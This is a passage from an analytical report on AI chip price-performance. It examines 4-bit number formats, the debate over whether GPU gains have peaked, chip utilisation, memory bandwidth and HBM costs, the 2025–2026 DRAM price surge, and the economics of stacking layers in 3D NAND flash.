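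Choosing the scale factor well also makes short numbers more accurate. Most numbers in a network are close to zero, so a developer can cut off the rare large values and use the available codes for the common small ones. In his 2026 talk, Dally said this makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6. NVFP4 already uses this method, so forecasters should not count it as a future gain.

Huang and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, report that training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model was about 1.9 times as fast with NVFP4 as with an 8-bit format. For inference, they report a peak speed up to three times as high on the same hardware. The gain can be smaller in practice, because the chip has to convert numbers to 4 bits just before multiplying them.

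The loss of accuracy seems small. Converting the language model DeepSeek-R1 from 8 bits to NVFP4 after training lowered its score from 85 to 84 on MMLU-Pro and from 81 to 80 on a test of graduate-level science questions. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 89 to 91, which suggests that some of these differences are noise.

Developers of leading open models now use 4-bit numbers during training too. DeepSeek-V4 stores most of its parameters in a 4-bit format and others in 8 bits. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models use MXFP4 for over 90% of their parameters. But attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to earlier ones, is still risky at 4 bits. Some of its numbers lie between 0 and 1, and most of those are close to 0, so they need an extra rescaling step.

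### What is left below 4 bits

Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. If each halving doubles speed, as it usually does, shorter formats could make chips at most four times as fast. The practical limit is lower because the formats also have to store scale factors. With an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers, NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per number and a 2-bit format would take 2.5, so switching would cut the data by a factor of 1.8 rather than 2.

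Accuracy probably sets a tighter limit. Tim Dettmers and Luke Zettlemoyer ran more than 35,000 experiments on models with up to 176 billion parameters, storing each parameter in 3 to 8 bits. For a given amount of memory, a developer can choose a larger model with shorter numbers or a smaller model with longer ones. Four bits was almost always the best choice. At 3 bits, the harm from rounding errors outweighed the benefit of the extra parameters.

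Those experiments covered finished models. In 2024, Tanishq Kumar and colleagues studied training by fitting a scaling law to 465 runs. Under this law, a model trained with shorter numbers performs like one with fewer parameters, and each bit removed harms performance more than the last. They estimated that training with 7 to 8 bits makes the best use of computation. However, their largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and the tests predate Nvidia's NVFP4, whose finer scale factors have made 4-bit training more practical than that estimate suggests.

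Doubling a chip's speed with a shorter format also may not halve the cost of training. If a 2-bit format were twice as fast but the model needed 36% more training text, the net gain would be 2 / 1.36, or about 1.5-fold.

Some numbers are already stored in fewer than 4 bits. Huang and colleagues describe methods that store a language model's record of earlier text in about 3 bits per number, and a video model's equivalent record in 2. This saves memory, but the chip has to convert the numbers to a longer format before using them, so the arithmetic takes as much computation as before.

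Experts disagree about how much more is possible. Dettmers (2026) writes in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* that research on shortening numbers was already reaching diminishing returns by 2024, which was partly why he changed fields. In his 2026 talk, Dally called the next step after 4 bits "harder" than earlier ones but saw room for several more doublings. He suggested that formats could go well below 4 bits, and that clever coding could store some numbers in less than one bit on average.

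Dally also favours logarithmic numbers, which store only an exponent with a fractional part. In his 4-bit example, the largest rounding error is 9%, compared with 13% for a floating-point format of the same length. Two logarithmic numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. Adding the numbers themselves is harder, but the chip can postpone most of that work until the end of a long sum. He concedes that the format has had little commercial success because floating-point numbers are almost as good.

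### Did GPUs peak in 2018?

In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers argued that GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018". He wrote that later gains came from features that designers could add only once: 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory, hardware for moving blocks of data, 8-bit numbers and finally 4-bit numbers. Any further change to number formats would have to trade speed against memory use. He expected improvements to whole racks of GPUs to run out in 2026 or 2027.

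His dates don't fit his argument well. Del Sozzo and colleagues date Nvidia's first hardware support for 16-bit numbers and its first high-bandwidth memory to 2016, and tensor cores to 2017. Half of the features on his list therefore arrived before the supposed peak.

The claim is also inconsistent with chip prices. The V100 of 2017 already had tensor cores and 16-bit arithmetic, so comparing it with later chips at 16 bits excludes the gains from most of the features on the list. Zheng and colleagues put the price of a trillion 16-bit operations per second at $92 for the V100 and $16 to $18 for the B200 of 2024. Speed per dollar therefore rose more than fivefold in seven years, or 26 to 28% a year.

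But that is well below their fitted trend of 43% a year, which includes a GPU from before tensor cores. Some of the past growth was a one-time gain, as Dettmers says, and progress has been slower without it.

The most recent improvement, from the H100 to the GB200, came partly from another one-time gain. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates the full cost per GPU at about $45,000 for an H100 system and $55,000 for a GB200 system. The GB200's GPU is 2.5 times as fast in a 16-bit format, so speed per dollar roughly doubled in about two years. Nvidia similarly claims nearly twice the training performance per dollar for Blackwell, though Patel and Nishball (2025), who ran their own benchmarks, warn that such comparisons are less simple than Nvidia suggests.

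Each of these newer GPUs contains two large processor dies instead of one, made with a similar process. Buyers got twice as much silicon for about 22% more money. Nvidia could afford this because processor silicon is a small part of an AI chip's production cost. Nvidia could add more dies in future, but they would need more power and faster memory.

Blackwell Ultra, the design used in the B300, supports Dettmers's point about trade-offs. It is up to 50% faster than the first Blackwell chips with 4-bit numbers, but *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Nvidia gave up speed in 8-bit integer and 64-bit arithmetic to achieve this. Blackwell Ultra also uses 200 watts more.

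The next generation, Rubin, is harder to reconcile with his forecast that GPUs would no longer improve meaningfully. Rubin is about 3.6 times as fast as the B300 with numbers of the same length, so shorter formats don't explain the gain. Extra dies don't explain it either, because SemiAnalysis reports that Rubin, like the B300, has two large processor dies. Whether operations also got cheaper depends on Rubin's price.

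### How much room utilisation leaves

Dan Fu, a researcher at the University of California, San Diego, and the AI company Together AI, replied to Dettmers within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that leading training runs use only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and that inference often uses less than 10%. Better software and 4-bit training could therefore produce large gains on existing hardware. Fu also argued that current models are poor evidence of what the newest chips can do, because developers trained those models on older chips. The two men later debated the question on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers stressed the overhead of moving data to and from memory.

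Fu's figure of 20% is realistic, but shorter formats account for part of the unused speed. Nesov quotes Meta's announcement that it trained Llama 4 Behemoth in an 8-bit format at 390 trillion operations per second per GPU, which is about 20% of an H100's 8-bit peak. Llama 3.1 had reached roughly 400 trillion on the same type of chip with 16-bit numbers, or about 40% of the 16-bit peak, which is half the 8-bit peak. The 8-bit format doubled the theoretical speed, but Meta's GPUs did no more operations per second than before. The models had different designs, so the format may not be the reason.

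Published figures can differ for the same reason. Baobao Algorithm Notes' *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?* estimates DeepSeek-V3's utilisation at about 37%, while Fu puts it at about 20%. The two figures nearly agree if the first is a share of the chip's 16-bit peak and the second is a share of its 8-bit peak.

Software can recover some of the lost speed. Dally reports that it made unchanged A100s up to 2.5 times as fast over two and a half years. According to his 2026 talk, Nvidia's engineers made one benchmark run 2.5 to 3 times as fast on the H100 in six months, although they had done hardly any tuning before submitting the first result. Engineers have to repeat this work for each new chip, so average utilisation may stay low even though they improve it on every generation.

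Utilisation also has a ceiling. Going from 20% to 100% would give a fivefold gain, which is less than five years of hardware progress at 41% a year. Reaching 40%, as Llama 3.1 did, would give a twofold gain, or about two years' worth. To avoid counting the gain from 4-bit training twice, forecasters who measure price-performance at a chip's 4-bit peak also have to measure utilisation against that peak.

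Fu's point about older chips was correct when he made it. In Epoch AI's data, Blackwell chips did not account for most spending on AI chips until the second quarter of 2025, so developers had trained most of the models then in use on earlier generations. This delay postpones the gains from new chips but doesn't change how fast hardware improves. If chips stopped improving, models would keep benefiting only until developers had replaced their older hardware.

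## Memory: the part of an AI chip that has not been getting cheaper

Tensor cores and shorter number formats let a chip calculate faster, but it still has to fetch the numbers from memory, and memory has improved much more slowly. Memory now accounts for more than half the cost of making an AI chip. Its price has also risen steeply since late 2025, after decades of mostly falling.

### Why arithmetic waits for data

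A processor can't calculate faster than its arithmetic units allow, or faster than its memory supplies data. In 2009, Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson turned this into a simple formula, the roofline model:

speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

Bandwidth is measured in bytes (groups of eight bits) per second. Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic a program does with each byte it fetches. On a graph, speed rises with operations per byte until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat, like the edge of a roof.

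Nvidia's B300 can do 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and its memory delivers about 8 trillion bytes per second. A program therefore has to do about 560 operations for each byte it reads from memory to keep the arithmetic units busy.

Generating text for a single user comes nowhere near that. A language model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. For every token, the chip reads each parameter once and does two operations with it. At two operations per byte, the roofline speed is 16 trillion operations per second, or 0.4% of the peak. Reading the parameters takes almost 9 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.03 milliseconds. The user therefore gets at most 114 tokens per second, and a chip with ten times the arithmetic speed but the same memory bandwidth would have the same limit.

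Companies get around this by serving many users at once. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for everyone's next token, so with 280 users the program does 560 operations per byte. In theory, the chip then generates about 32,000 tokens per second.

But the model also keeps a record of each conversation, which the chip has to read again for every new token and can't share between users. In a model built like Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, this record takes up about 1.6 gigabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens, even at 8 bits per number. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so after storing the parameters it has room for about 133 such conversations. To produce one token for each, it has to read all 288 gigabytes, which takes 36 milliseconds. The chip therefore produces about 3,700 tokens per second, or 11% of what its arithmetic units could manage. This is consistent with Dan Fu's observation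 that inference often uses less than 10% of a chip's peak speed.

This problem affects training less because each parameter is used for thousands of tokens at a time. For inference, the amount of memory matters as well as its bandwidth, because more memory lets more users share each reading of the parameters. Shorter number formats help with both. Storing everything in 4 bits instead of 8 would more than double the tokens per second in the example, because the chip would have room for more users and less to read for each one. Inference will also lose this source of progress when number formats stop getting shorter.

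### The memory wall

Arithmetic speed has long been growing faster than memory bandwidth and size, and engineers call this widening gap the memory wall. For the fastest Nvidia datacentre GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth grew 29.6% a year and memory size 29.8%, while 16-bit speed grew 68.7%. Speed per unit of bandwidth therefore grew about 30% a year. At that rate, after ten years a program has to do 14 times as many operations with each byte to use the chip fully.

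Memory bandwidth is still growing more slowly than arithmetic speed in Nvidia's newest chips. Rubin has about 22 trillion bytes per second of bandwidth, 2.75 times as much as the B300, but it does 4-bit arithmetic about 3.6 times as fast.

Memory has improved slowly per dollar. Among the same GPUs, memory size per dollar grew 5.8% a year and bandwidth per dollar 5.6% in nominal prices, or about 8% a year after adjusting for inflation of about 2.5%. At nominal rates, a dollar would buy 1.7 times as much bandwidth after ten years, but about 24 times as much 16-bit speed.

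These rates use the price of the whole GPU, which includes Nvidia's profit margin, so they don't measure the cost of memory itself. Bandwidth per dollar has also improved faster than the long trend recently, roughly doubling in one generation. An H100 has a bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second and cost about $30,000 in 2023, while a B200 has 8 trillion and sells for roughly $32,000. But one generation is weak evidence against an 18-year trend, so a forecaster interested in inference should still expect much slower progress than the trend in operations per dollar suggests.

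### How DRAM stores a bit

Almost every computer uses DRAM as its main memory. Each DRAM cell has one transistor and one capacitor, which stores electric charge. A charged capacitor represents a 1 and an empty one a 0. The transistor is a switch between the capacitor and a long wire that many cells share.

The chip reads the cell by opening the gate and letting the charge spread onto the wire. A capacitor of 10 femtofarads at 1 volt holds about 60,000 electrons. If the wire has four times the capacitance of the cell and starts at half a volt, the wire's voltage changes by only 0.1 volts. An amplifier detects the change and writes the bit back, because reading has destroyed it. Charge also leaks, so the chip has to rewrite every cell many times a second.

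DRAM is harder to shrink than logic because a DRAM capacitor, unlike a logic transistor, has to hold nearly the same charge however small it gets. Otherwise the amplifier that reads it can't distinguish a 1 from a 0. The charge depends on the area of the capacitor's walls, so manufacturers build it as a tall, narrow cylinder. If they halve the width, they have to double the height to keep the same area, which makes the ratio of height to width four times as large. Such thin columns are hard to etch and tend to lean against each other. A thinner insulating layer would also let the capacitor hold more charge, but the charge would leak faster.

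### What HBM changes, and what it costs

High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, uses the same kind of cell. Manufacturers stack 8 to 16 DRAM chips, connect them with vertical wires through the silicon, and place the stack right beside the processor. This design allows many more data wires. A stack of HBM3E, the type in the B300, has 1,024, while an ordinary memory module has 64. If each wire carries 8 billion bits per second, a stack delivers about a trillion bytes per second, about 20 times as much as a typical module of ordinary server memory. The B300 has eight stacks.

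That many wires can't run across a normal circuit board, so HBM needs the advanced packaging that adds over $1,000 to the cost of a B200. Stacking also wastes chips. If each of 12 layers has a 99% chance of surviving the process, only 89% of the stacks work. According to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*, HBM costs roughly three times as much to manufacture as ordinary DRAM.

HBM therefore made memory faster without making it cheaper. It accounts for much of the growth in the bandwidth of datacentre GPUs since 2016. Gaming graphics cards still use GDDR, a slower and cheaper type of DRAM.

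### What 3D DRAM would change

Doubling the layers in an HBM stack takes twice as many finished chips, so it doesn't lower the cost per bit. Monolithic 3D DRAM, which manufacturers are still developing, would instead build many layers of cells on a single chip, as flash storage already does. In most designs, the capacitors lie on their sides, and the manufacturer etches through all the layers at once. Adding a layer would then cost much less than making another chip.

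A capacitor lying on its side takes up far more of the chip's surface than one standing upright. If it took up ten times the area, a chip would need ten layers to match today's density and 100 layers to reach ten times that density. Each layer also needs good transistors, which usually requires growing a stack of near-perfect crystal layers. Flash cells are simpler because they have no separate capacitor.

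If 3D DRAM worked, it would make capacity cheaper and remove the need for ever taller capacitors. It would not raise bandwidth by itself, because data would still have to leave the chip through a limited number of wires. Forecasters should treat it as a possible source of progress in the 2030s, not as part of the current trend.

### Where the money goes

Epoch AI estimated that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52% of what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on AI chip parts in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the processor silicon stayed at 13 to 14%, packaging fell from 19% to 15%, and everything else fell from 15% to about 10%. Total estimated spending on parts grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for two-thirds of the increase.

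The estimates rely on uncertain prices. If only the cost of memory is uncertain, memory's share of the total cost was 48 to 56% at the start and 60 to 67% at the end, so the rise is probably real. If every other cost were also wrong in the opposite direction, the two ranges would overlap.

Memory's share of a chip's cost can rise even if the price per gigabyte doesn't, because newer chips carry more memory: 80 gigabytes in an H100, 192 in a B200 and 288 in a B300.

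Still, cheaper transistors now lower only a small part of an AI chip's cost. Halving the price of processor silicon would cut the total cost of the chip's parts by only about 6.5%, while halving the price of HBM would cut it by more than 30%.

Because silicon is a small share of the cost of a chip's parts, designers can add arithmetic units without raising the total cost much. If Nvidia doubled the silicon in a chip and changed nothing else, the parts would cost 13% more, and peak speed per dollar of parts would rise by 77%. But a program limited by memory would run no faster, so its performance per dollar would fall by about 12%. Published price-performance can therefore keep rising quickly while the cost of generating text falls much more slowly.

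Memory adds to the cost of AI chips and also limits how many can be made. In 2025, the same four companies used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging by value, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor silicon, according to Epoch AI. They could get more silicon by outbidding phone makers, but to get more HBM they had to wait for manufacturers to build new capacity or convert production lines from ordinary DRAM.

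### The price reversal of 2025 and 2026

DRAM makers had almost run out of stock by late 2025, according to TelecomLead's *Global DRAM Market Poised for Strong Price Surge in Late 2025*. Prices then rose faster than analysts expected. In December 2025, Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices* forecast an increase of 20% or more for the first quarter of 2026. I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* reports that TrendForce later projected an increase of 90 to 95% for ordinary DRAM in the same quarter.

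The table shows TrendForce's estimates of worldwide DRAM revenue. The last two figures come from Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) and *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). First-quarter revenue is calculated from the second-quarter growth rate.

| Quarter | DRAM revenue | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $41.4 billion | +31% |
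| Q4 2025 | $53.6 billion | +29% |
| Q1 2026 | $97.0 billion | +81% |
| Q2 2026 | $154.7 billion | +60% |
| Q3 2026 | $192.6 billion | +25% |

Counterpoint, another research firm, puts revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* compares this with growth of only about 4% in shipments, measured in bits. Since revenue is price times quantity, the average price per bit seems to have risen by a factor of 4.69 / 1.04, or about 4.5.

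However, the two percentages cover different periods. According to 东方财富网's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元 同比大增369%* (2026), a Chinese report on the same figures, shipments grew 4% from the previous quarter, not the previous year. Combined with TrendForce's 24.5% growth in revenue, that implies prices rose about 20% in a single quarter. If shipments grew 10 to 25% over the full year, the average price rose by a factor of 3.8 to 4.3.

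A roughly fourfold rise fits the other evidence. Counterpoint's average price for the quarter was $1.90 per gigabit (a billion bits), so a rise of that size would put the price a year earlier at about 45 cents. The contract price of one common 16-gigabit chip rose 5.5-fold, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. The average rose less, partly because it includes HBM.

### Why ordinary memory ran short

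AI companies need ordinary DRAM as well as HBM, because every group of GPUs works with a CPU that has its own memory. AI agents, which run programs and use other software, need more CPU work than chatbots do. According to Counterpoint figures in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), AI datacentres used to have four GPUs for each CPU, now have two, and are moving towards one. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, each CPU has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation.

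At $1.90 per gigabit, the CPU's memory would cost about $23,000, compared with $5,400 at 45 cents. With two GPUs per CPU, the price rise adds almost $9,000 per GPU to the cost of a system. Price-performance estimates that count only the GPU omit this increase. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* also excludes the CPU and its memory.

Supply could not respond quickly. HBM takes up roughly three times as much silicon per bit as ordinary DRAM, so making more HBM leaves much less capacity for ordinary DRAM. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) also cites shortages of components, packaging and testing capacity. Counterpoint doesn't expect most of the major new factories to start production until 2028. Cloud companies accepted higher prices to secure supply, and other buyers had to match them or go without. Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20%.

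TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory (DRAM and flash storage) will account for 47% of capital spending by the big cloud companies in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total spending grows by half. If that happens, their spending on everything else would fall by about 9%.

### Why HBM prices lagged behind

The price of HBM, the memory that matters most for the price of an AI chip, did not rise with that of ordinary DRAM at first. In the second quarter of 2026, HBM was cheaper than a year earlier, according to GamesBeat's *DRAM chip prices expected to rise again as agentic AI grows*. Older HBM3E had become cheaper, and its more expensive successor, HBM4, was late. Contracts also protected buyers. By December 2025, before most of the surge, Micron, one of the three large DRAM makers, had agreed prices and volumes for all its 2026 HBM.

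By mid-2026, HBM was selling for about the same price per bit as ordinary DRAM, even though it costs three times as much to make. A wafer of HBM holds about a third as many bits as a wafer of DRAM, so at equal prices per bit it brings in about a third of the revenue, which gives manufacturers little reason to keep making it. TechInsights expects HBM to become more expensive relative to other memory for the rest of the decade.

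The change may have started. TrendForce forecast that third-quarter prices would rise more slowly for all DRAM, including HBM, than for ordinary DRAM alone. For the fourth quarter, it forecast the reverse, with prices rising 15 to 20% for all DRAM and 10 to 15% for ordinary DRAM. That suggests HBM is now pushing the average up, partly because buyers are moving to HBM4. Counterpoint's research director, MS Hwang, says HBM4 is heading towards $4 per gigabit.

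The HBM in a B200 costs about $2,900, or $1.89 per gigabit. At $4 per gigabit, it would cost about $6,100, raising the chip's production cost from $6,400 to about $9,600. The effect on customers would also depend on Nvidia's pricing. If Nvidia added only the extra cost to its price of $32,000, customers would pay 10% more. If it kept its gross margin at 80%, they would pay 50% more, which would cancel almost a year and a half of progress at the long-run rate of 33% a year.

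### A cycle or a lasting change?

DRAM has a long history of shortages followed by gluts. High prices encourage manufacturers to build factories, which take years to open and then often produce more than buyers want. In the previous boom, the price of server memory peaked at about $1 per gigabit in 2018 and later fell as low as 20 to 30 cents.

Production costs suggest that this is another cycle. TechInsights' *$1.6 Trillion in Profit* (2026) attributes the industry's extra revenue to pricing power and notes that the cost of making each bit is still falling. 박's *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (2026) reports a gross margin of 89.5% for CXMT, a Chinese DRAM maker whose market share rose from 5% to 9% in a year. At that margin, CXMT charges more than nine times what production costs. If competition cut the margin to 40%, prices would fall by over 80% without any improvement in technology.

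Long-term contracts are the main reason to expect this cycle to be different. Memory makers have committed up to 70% of their capacity under agreements lasting three to five years, according to *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026). Such agreements often set a minimum and a maximum price. The maximums already cover nearly half of the volume buyers purchase, which is one reason TrendForce expects price increases to slow. The minimums will delay a fall in prices when supply catches up.

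Micron expects shortages to continue beyond 2027, although it has an obvious interest in customers believing this. TechInsights expects profit margins to settle above their past averages even after the boom, and says robots could increase demand further. Others in the industry think prices are close to levelling off, but hardly anyone predicts a fall soon.

The evidence fits a long price cycle better than a permanent rise. Prices this far above production costs attract competitors, and the new factories due in 2028 should weaken the manufacturers' position. Until then, AI forecasts should assume that memory stays expensive. More factories won't, however, fix the slow progress of the DRAM cell.

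The price surge can also distort trends measured in the next few years. If prices fell back to a quarter of their 2026 level by 2031, the amount of memory a dollar buys would grow 32% a year, even if the technology had not improved.

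## 3D NAND: a trend that continued by building upward

After DRAM became hard to shrink, its cost fell slowly. NAND flash, the memory in phones and solid-state drives (SSDs), reached a similar limit around 2010, but its manufacturers stopped trying to shrink the cells and began stacking them, which kept the cost of storage falling by about a fifth each year.

### How flash stores bits

A flash cell is a transistor with an extra layer that can hold electrons. Insulation around this layer keeps the electrons in place for years without power. To write a bit, the chip applies a high voltage that pulls electrons through the insulation. The trapped electrons partly cancel the gate's effect, so the transistor needs a higher voltage to switch on. To read the bit, the chip applies an intermediate voltage and checks whether current flows.

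A cell can also store several bits if the chip can distinguish several levels of charge. Storing n bits takes 2ⁿ levels, so three bits take eight and four take 16. The fourth bit adds a third to the capacity but halves the gap between levels. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *NAND Flash Monopoly Broken?*, report that Samsung's four-bit cells were 40% denser than its three-bit cells in one generation, but only 20% denser two generations later. A five-bit chip from another manufacturer, Solidigm, failed because it cost too much to make.

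The number of electrons also limited how far flat NAND could shrink. Halving a cell's length and width leaves room for only about a quarter as many electrons. If a cell holds 100 electrons and stores three bits, only about 14 electrons separate one charge level from the next, so losing a few can corrupt the data. Closely packed cells also disturb each other's charge.

### How manufacturers build upward

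Stacking let manufacturers fit more cells on a chip without making each one smaller. The main steps are:

1. Deposit alternating films of two insulators, silicon oxide and silicon nitride, each 20 to 30 nm thick.
2. Etch holes through the whole stack with a plasma.
3. Line each hole with thin films that trap charge, and with silicon to carry current.
4. Cut slits through the stack, dissolve the nitride through them and fill the gaps with tungsten. Each tungsten sheet acts as the gate for every cell at its level.
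5. Cut the edge of the stack into a staircase so that a wire can reach each sheet.

In 3D NAND, a memory cell forms wherever a hole crosses a tungsten layer, so one hole through 128 layers makes 128 cells. The manufacturer prints the pattern of holes once for all 128 layers, which costs far less than printing each layer separately.

The holes are the hardest part to make. In a 128-layer chip, they are about 120 nm wide and 6 to 8 micrometres deep, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Is There A Limit To The Number of Layers In 3D-NAND?*, which makes them roughly 50 to 70 times as deep as they are wide. Manufacturers get around the depth limit by building one stack, etching it, then building another on top. SK Hynix's 238-layer chip has two stacks of 119 layers.

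Manufacturers have also moved the circuits that control the cells from beside the cells to underneath them. Some now make these circuits on a separate wafer and bond the two wafers together, which saves space and avoids exposing the circuits to the heat of making the cells.

### From 24 layers to more than 400

Toshiba proposed a 3D structure in 2007, and Samsung sold the first product in 2013, with 24 layers. By 2022, Micron was shipping chips with 232 layers. The table shows the main chips from three manufacturers in late 2026, with densities in billions of bits per square millimetre.

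| Manufacturer | Layers | Status | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 286 | In production since April 2024 | 17 |
| Samsung | about 430 | Low-volume production planned from August 2026 | 28 |
| Samsung | over 500 | Research chip, due to be presented in February 2027 | 42 |
| SK Hynix | 321 | In production | 20 |
| SK Hynix | 375 | Production planned for late 2026 | – |
| Kioxia | 218 | In production | – |
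| Kioxia | 332 | Samples and first production in July 2026 | 29 |

TrendForce's *The Race to 400-Layer NAND* (2026) provides most of the layer counts for chips in production, and Tom's Hardware's *Samsung unveils 10th Gen V-NAND* provides several of the densities. The production dates for the newest Kioxia and Samsung chips come from 许's Chinese report *韩日NAND竞争白热化*. The figures for the 500-layer chip come from Downing's *Samsung to reveal 500-plus-layer NAND with 1.5Tb per die in February* (2026).

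More layers do not always mean higher bit density. *Kioxia and Sandisk sample world's densest 3D NAND* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Kioxia's 332-layer chip is slightly denser than Samsung's chip with about 430 layers. Forecasters should therefore track density, or better still cost, rather than layer count.

Growth in bit density has slowed. Counterpoint Research's *Scaling to 1,000-Layer 3D NAND in the AI Era* (2024) gives densities of 1 billion bits per square millimetre for early 3D NAND and 14.6 billion for a 232-layer chip, which implies growth of about 35% a year from 2013 to 2022. Growth from 14.6 billion to Kioxia's 29 billion in 2026 is about 19% a year.

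### How much cheaper each bit became

Patel and colleagues estimate that the manufacturing cost of each bit fell about 21% a year over the first decade of 3D NAND, while density grew about 30% a year. At those rates, the cost of a finished wafer rose only about 3% a year (0.79 × 1.30 ≈ 1.03), so nearly all of the extra density went into lowering the cost per bit. From 2018 to 2022, the industry spent a roughly constant $15 billion a year on NAND equipment, yet its total capacity grew by more than 30% a year.

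Costs had probably fallen even faster with flat NAND. Blocks and Files' *Kioxia plots tech route to 1,000 layer 3D NAND by 2027* (2024) reports that Western Digital told investors 3D NAND needed more capital than flat NAND and reduced costs less. Western Digital was explaining why it planned to introduce new generations less often, so it had a reason to stress the point. But Counterpoint's report also describes a slowdown, even though it draws heavily on material from the toolmaker Lam Research and promotes Lam's machines for adding layers.

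Micron expected the decline to slow further, to an annual rate in the low to mid-teens. Over a ten-year forecast, the number of bits that can be manufactured per dollar grows about 11-fold if the cost per bit falls 21% a year, but only fourfold if it falls 13%.

### Why more layers bring smaller savings

Part of a wafer's cost is the same however many layers it has, including the bare silicon, the control circuits and the printing of the holes. The rest grows with the number of layers. If a is the fixed cost, b the cost of each layer and N the number of layers, then

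wafer cost = a + bN

The number of bits is proportional to N, so

cost per bit ∝ (a + bN) / N = a/N + b

More layers spread the fixed cost over more bits but don't reduce b. The table illustrates this with invented values, a = 100 and b = 0.5. The last column adds another cost, which the next paragraphs explain.

| Layers | Wafer cost | Cost per bit | Saving from previous row | Cost per bit if etching slows |
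|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 1.50 | – | 1.56 |
| 200 | 200 | 1.00 | 33% | 1.13 |
| 400 | 300 | 0.75 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 | 20% | 1.23 |

Going from 100 to 200 layers cuts the cost per bit by a third, while going from 400 to 1,000 cuts it by only a fifth, despite adding six times as many layers. No number of layers could bring the cost per bit below 0.5.

Most of b is machine time. Each layer needs its own films, and a taller stack takes longer to etch. If a machine spends twice as long on each wafer, the manufacturer needs twice as many machines to make as many wafers. Maarten Rosmeulen of the research centre imec told Semiconductor Engineering that adding layers saves less once these steps dominate the process, unless the steps become more efficient.

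Etching also slows as a hole gets deeper, because fewer etching particles reach the bottom. If the speed is inversely proportional to depth, etching time grows with the square of the depth. The last column of the table allows for this by adding 0.000625 × N² to the wafer cost. The coefficient was chosen so that the cost per bit is lowest at 400 layers and rises beyond that. In 1965, Moore described the same kind of minimum in the cost per component as the number of components on a chip increases.

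Building several shorter stacks avoids the deepest holes, but the manufacturer has to repeat the etching and line up each stack with the one below. Samsung's newest chip has about 430 layers in three stacks, or about 143 per stack. In 2023, manufacturers could build at most 128 layers in one stack. Recent growth in the number of layers has therefore come mainly from repeating the process to add more stacks.

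Taller stacks cause other problems. The films pull on the wafer until it warps, and narrow structures can lean over and stick together. In an interview about the *V10 BV-NAND*, Samsung engineers named warping as one of the biggest obstacles to passing 400 layers. They also said that extra layers can raise power use and make cells less reliable.

Better machines can reduce b. Lam says its latest equipment, which etches at temperatures as low as −60°C, works 2.5 times as fast as conventional etching and can make holes 10 micrometres deep. Manufacturers can also use thinner films or place the holes closer together. But the holes can't get much narrower, because they have to fit all the films that form the cell.

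A b of 0.5 is probably too high for the past. With that value, going from 24 to 232 layers would nearly double the cost of a wafer, but growth of 3% a year over nine years would raise it by only about 30%. With a smaller b, diminishing returns set in later.

Samsung's recent plans suggest that its newest chips are not yet its cheapest way to store data. The company presented its chip with about 430 layers as a product for AI datacentres, but it may now reserve the chip for expensive phones and laptops (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung's groundbreaking new storage could be limited to on-device AI products*). To supply datacentres, it reportedly plans to increase production of the previous generation in China fivefold by November 2027 (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung may increase its NAND production to meet AI data center demand*). These plans could also mean that Samsung can't yet make enough of the new chips.

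### Forecasts that failed in both directions

In 2016, experts thought technical problems might stop 3D NAND at around 300 layers. SK Hynix now sells chips with 321. The problems were real, but manufacturers found ways around them, including stacking, bonding and better etching.

Optimistic forecasts were also wrong. In 2024, Kioxia extrapolated the growth from 24 layers in 2014 to 238 in 2022, about 33% a year, and predicted that 1,000 layers would be possible by 2027. At that rate, the leading chip of 2026 would have had about 745 layers instead of about 430. Kioxia also predicted a density of 100 billion bits per square millimetre for 2027, more than twice that of Samsung's research chip. The company later said this was a technology prediction, not a product plan.

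Individual companies have also missed their targets. Jones notes in the 2020 presentation *Economics in the 3D Era* that SK Hynix had talked about 500 layers in 2025 and 800 in 2030. The company has since reduced the planned layer count of its next chip from about 400 to 375 because taller stacks were too complex to manufacture. Samsung's newest generation also missed its original 2025 date, according to Borecraft's *Kioxia ramps 332-layer NAND as Samsung and SK Hynix pull back*.

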